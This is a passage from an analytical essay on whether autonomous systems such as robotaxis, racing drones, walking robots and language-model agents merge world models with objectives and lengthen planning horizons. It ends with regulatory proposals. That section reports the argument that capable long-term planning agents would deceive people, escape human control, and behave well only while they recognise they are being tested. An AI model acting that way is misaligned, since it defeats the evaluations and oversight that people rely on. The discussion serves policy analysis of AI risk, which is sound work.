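Language models have since weakened part of Drexler's case, because a company can now get many services from one general network instead of assembling many specialized ones. Drexler thought someone would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it. His argument shows that bounded services could be competitive, but not that they would displace agents with longer-term goals.

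### Self-driving cars

Autonomous driving provides more evidence about the pressure to merge the world model with the objective than about the pressure to lengthen the objective's horizon. Most trips are short, the passenger chooses the destination, and there is no demand for cars that prepare for next month.

The robotaxi company Waymo once used many specialized models, including one to detect pedestrians and another to read traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this approach "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. The company now uses fewer, larger models.

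Waymo has adopted joint training but kept a safety check outside the part of its system that proposes actions. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), error gradients pass through the whole model during training, but the model's components also produce explicit descriptions of objects and roads that engineers can check. One component predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. A separate validation layer then tests the path against physical limits and traffic laws, and it can block a path that risks a collision.

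Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further, developing end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. The companies say these systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo adds lidar, radar and detailed maps. The approach of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, is closer to Waymo's. It combines several AI components and checks manoeuvres against published formulas for safe distances, which Mobileye calls Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

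Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems, but they didn't meet its safety standard. Waymo also describes turning a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one as a "false summit", and Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* notes that Tesla is attempting this. Axios points out that strict safety standards would favour Waymo, which has had more than 15 years to build up tests and driving data.

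In a June analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. It estimated 47 fewer such crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 50. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception.

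These figures compare Waymo with human drivers, so they show that a jointly trained system with an independent validation layer can be much safer than a human driver. They can't show how much the validation layer contributes. Measuring that would require comparing cars with and without the layer, using the same sensors, maps and roads.

Waymo also uses world models in simulation. Waymo (2026) introduced one that generates synthetic camera and lidar data, so that the driving system can practise rare events such as meeting a car going the wrong way. The company trains the driving system, the simulator and the system that evaluates the driving from one shared foundation model. This saves work, but all three could share the same errors. If the foundation model misjudges how an unusual vehicle moves, the car might respond badly, the simulator might reproduce the mistake and the evaluator might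 miss it.

### Racing drones and walking robots

Racing drones allow a more direct comparison between planners and learned policies. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) tested three controllers on flying a drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. *Trajectory tracking* took hours to calculate the fastest route in advance, then used MPC to follow it on schedule. *Contouring control* also used MPC, but followed a simpler path and adjusted its own timing. The third controller was a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. All three started from the same simple model of the drone.

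| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s per lap, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% success | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% success | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The planners were slightly faster than the policy in the simple simulator but much less reliable, and on the real drone the policy was both faster and more reliable. Earlier researchers had made both planners work by flying less aggressively, with average laps of 5.8 and 6.12 seconds. In separate races with a more powerful drone, a learned policy beat three professional human pilots, although it had the advantage of an external camera system that tracked its position almost perfectly.

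Song and colleagues then looked for the cause. They first trained a policy on the planner's own objective of staying close to the precomputed route. It followed the route less closely than MPC did, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimizer. Next, they trained two policies by the same method on different objectives. The policy rewarded for following the route failed in the realistic simulator. The other passed every gate. Its reward at each step was

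$$r_k = d_{k-1} - d_k - 0.01\,\lVert \omega_k \rVert,$$

where $d_k$ is the distance to the next gate and $\omega_k$ is how fast the drone is rotating. It also received 10 points for finishing and lost 10 for a collision.

They conclude that the learned policy won because it had a better objective. A drone that has fallen behind a precomputed schedule may hit a gate while cutting a corner to catch up, whereas one rewarded for progress can take whatever route is now best. Standard MPC solvers can't optimize this progress reward because it lacks the smooth, bowl-shaped form they need.

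The trouble came from separating route planning from route following. The experiment is much weaker evidence against separating a world model from an objective, because the winning policy itself learned from a simulator and a reward that engineers had written separately. A planner that samples action sequences could in principle use the progress reward, but Song and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't isolate the effect of the horizon, since the policy learned from rewards over a whole race while the MPC controllers optimized over a short window.

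Another racing result fits their explanation less well. In the video game Gran Turismo, a learned policy achieved superhuman lap times with a reward for progress along the centre of the track and a penalty for hitting walls. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes this as the contouring-control objective without the planner. If that is right, removing the planner may have mattered more than changing the objective. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning is now the strongest demonstrated method for racing and drifting.

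Control of walking robots has moved in the same direction. *CTBC* (2025) reports that engineers long relied on MPC and similar methods, but model-free reinforcement learning has recently become prominent because it copes better with varied terrain. One reason is that a foot's contact with the ground changes the dynamics abruptly, which makes planning difficult (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026).

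Many robots combine model predictive control (MPC) with learning. Boston Dynamics has described using a learned policy to set the parameters of an MPC controller in Spot, its four-legged robot. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) reports that most such hybrids are hierarchical, and *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026) uses MPC to guide reinforcement learning for humanoids. Some humanoid companies have dropped the explicit planner. In 2025, Figure introduced Helix, which uses a slow vision-language model to steer a fast policy. Figure trains the two together.

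### Language-model agents

General AI agents show both pressures most clearly. Usually, a single language model reads the situation, writes out its reasoning and chooses the next action, and ordinary software carries it out. The model may predict consequences in words, but there is no separate world model or planner to calculate future states and score them. The agents that companies sell for office work and programming are therefore very different from LeCun's proposal.

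Developers also train these agents on increasingly long tasks. Silver and Sutton describe a shift from copying human examples toward feedback from results, such as when an agent writes code, runs it and sees what happens. If the reward depends on whether the finished program works, and training credits every earlier step with that reward, the objective extends to the end of the task. Moving from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks then extends the objective from an hour to a week.

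There is demand for more agentic AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superintelligence, argues that companies make their AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. In March 2025, the research organization METR measured software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated that the length of task leading agents could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best agent then managed tasks of about an hour, and newer agents can handle much longer ones.

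An agent can work on a long task with a short objective. Developers could use MONA to train an agent for week-long jobs, which would merge the modules but keep the objective short. A company whose rivals train on final results would need a strong reason to accept the loss in performance, which researchers have so far measured only on small problems.

### What favours keeping the parts separate

Some commercial pressures favor the separation. A company that wants to offer many services can train one world model and reuse it with different objectives. It may also need less data for each task, as HWM did compared with vision-language-action models. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) presents a walking controller that needs no training data collected in advance, because it learns about disturbances as it moves and adjusts its plans accordingly.

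These advantages are smaller where engineers have a fast, accurate simulator. Song and colleagues trained their racing policy in ten minutes on an ordinary workstation, so they could retrain it for a new goal. In a chemical plant or a hospital, trial and error is slow and dangerous, so a reusable predictor is more useful. AMI Labs is aiming at both markets.

Separate parts are also easier to inspect. If a robotaxi brakes for no apparent reason, an engineer can check whether it detected an object that wasn't there, whether it predicted that a cyclist would turn, or whether the validation layer rejected its planned path. With a single network that outputs only steering commands, the engineer has much less to examine. A regulator who has to certify the car faces the same difficulty, and Waymo argues that nobody can build trust with a black box.

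The advantages of a reusable, well-inspected world model don't favour a short objective, because the model works just as well for a planner that looks a year ahead, and many customers would pay more for that planner. Inaccurate models and limited computation give engineers reasons to keep objectives short, but those reasons weaken as models improve and computation gets cheaper. If developers respond only to commercial pressure, modular agents may well survive in some industries, but their objectives will probably get longer.

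### Rules on long-term planning

Governments could counter this pressure by regulating the objective. Michael Cohen, who also led the work on BoMAI, proposed this with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024). They define a *long-term planning agent* as an algorithm designed to produce plans and prefer those it expects to better serve a goal over a long time horizon. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control.

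They propose to forbid developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. They don't think safety tests would be enough, because an agent that recognized a test could behave well until it was over. Companies could still build powerful predictors and agents with short objectives. The rule would apply to long-term planners whether or not their modules were separate.

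The definition rightly concerns the objective horizon, but this is difficult to inspect. A regulator who checked only how many steps an agent simulates would wrongly pass TD-MPC2, while looking only for planners would miss a policy that pursues long-term objectives without planning. Regulators would therefore need both the developer's training records and tests of the finished agent.

Later proposals have tended to focus on autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as people give an agent more control. The European Union's AI Act includes level of autonomy among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Autonomy is easier to observe than an objective, but the two are different properties. A thermostat runs for years without supervision and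 has no long-term plan. An adviser that can only talk to its user might still steer them toward a goal years away.

A limit on objectives would also give companies a reason to break it. If every company in a market had to use short objectives, the first to secretly lengthen its own could offer customers something its rivals couldn't, and companies in countries without the rule could do so openly. The controls on resources are meant to help, because large computing clusters are easier to find than a changed reward function. They become less effective as capable agents need less computation.
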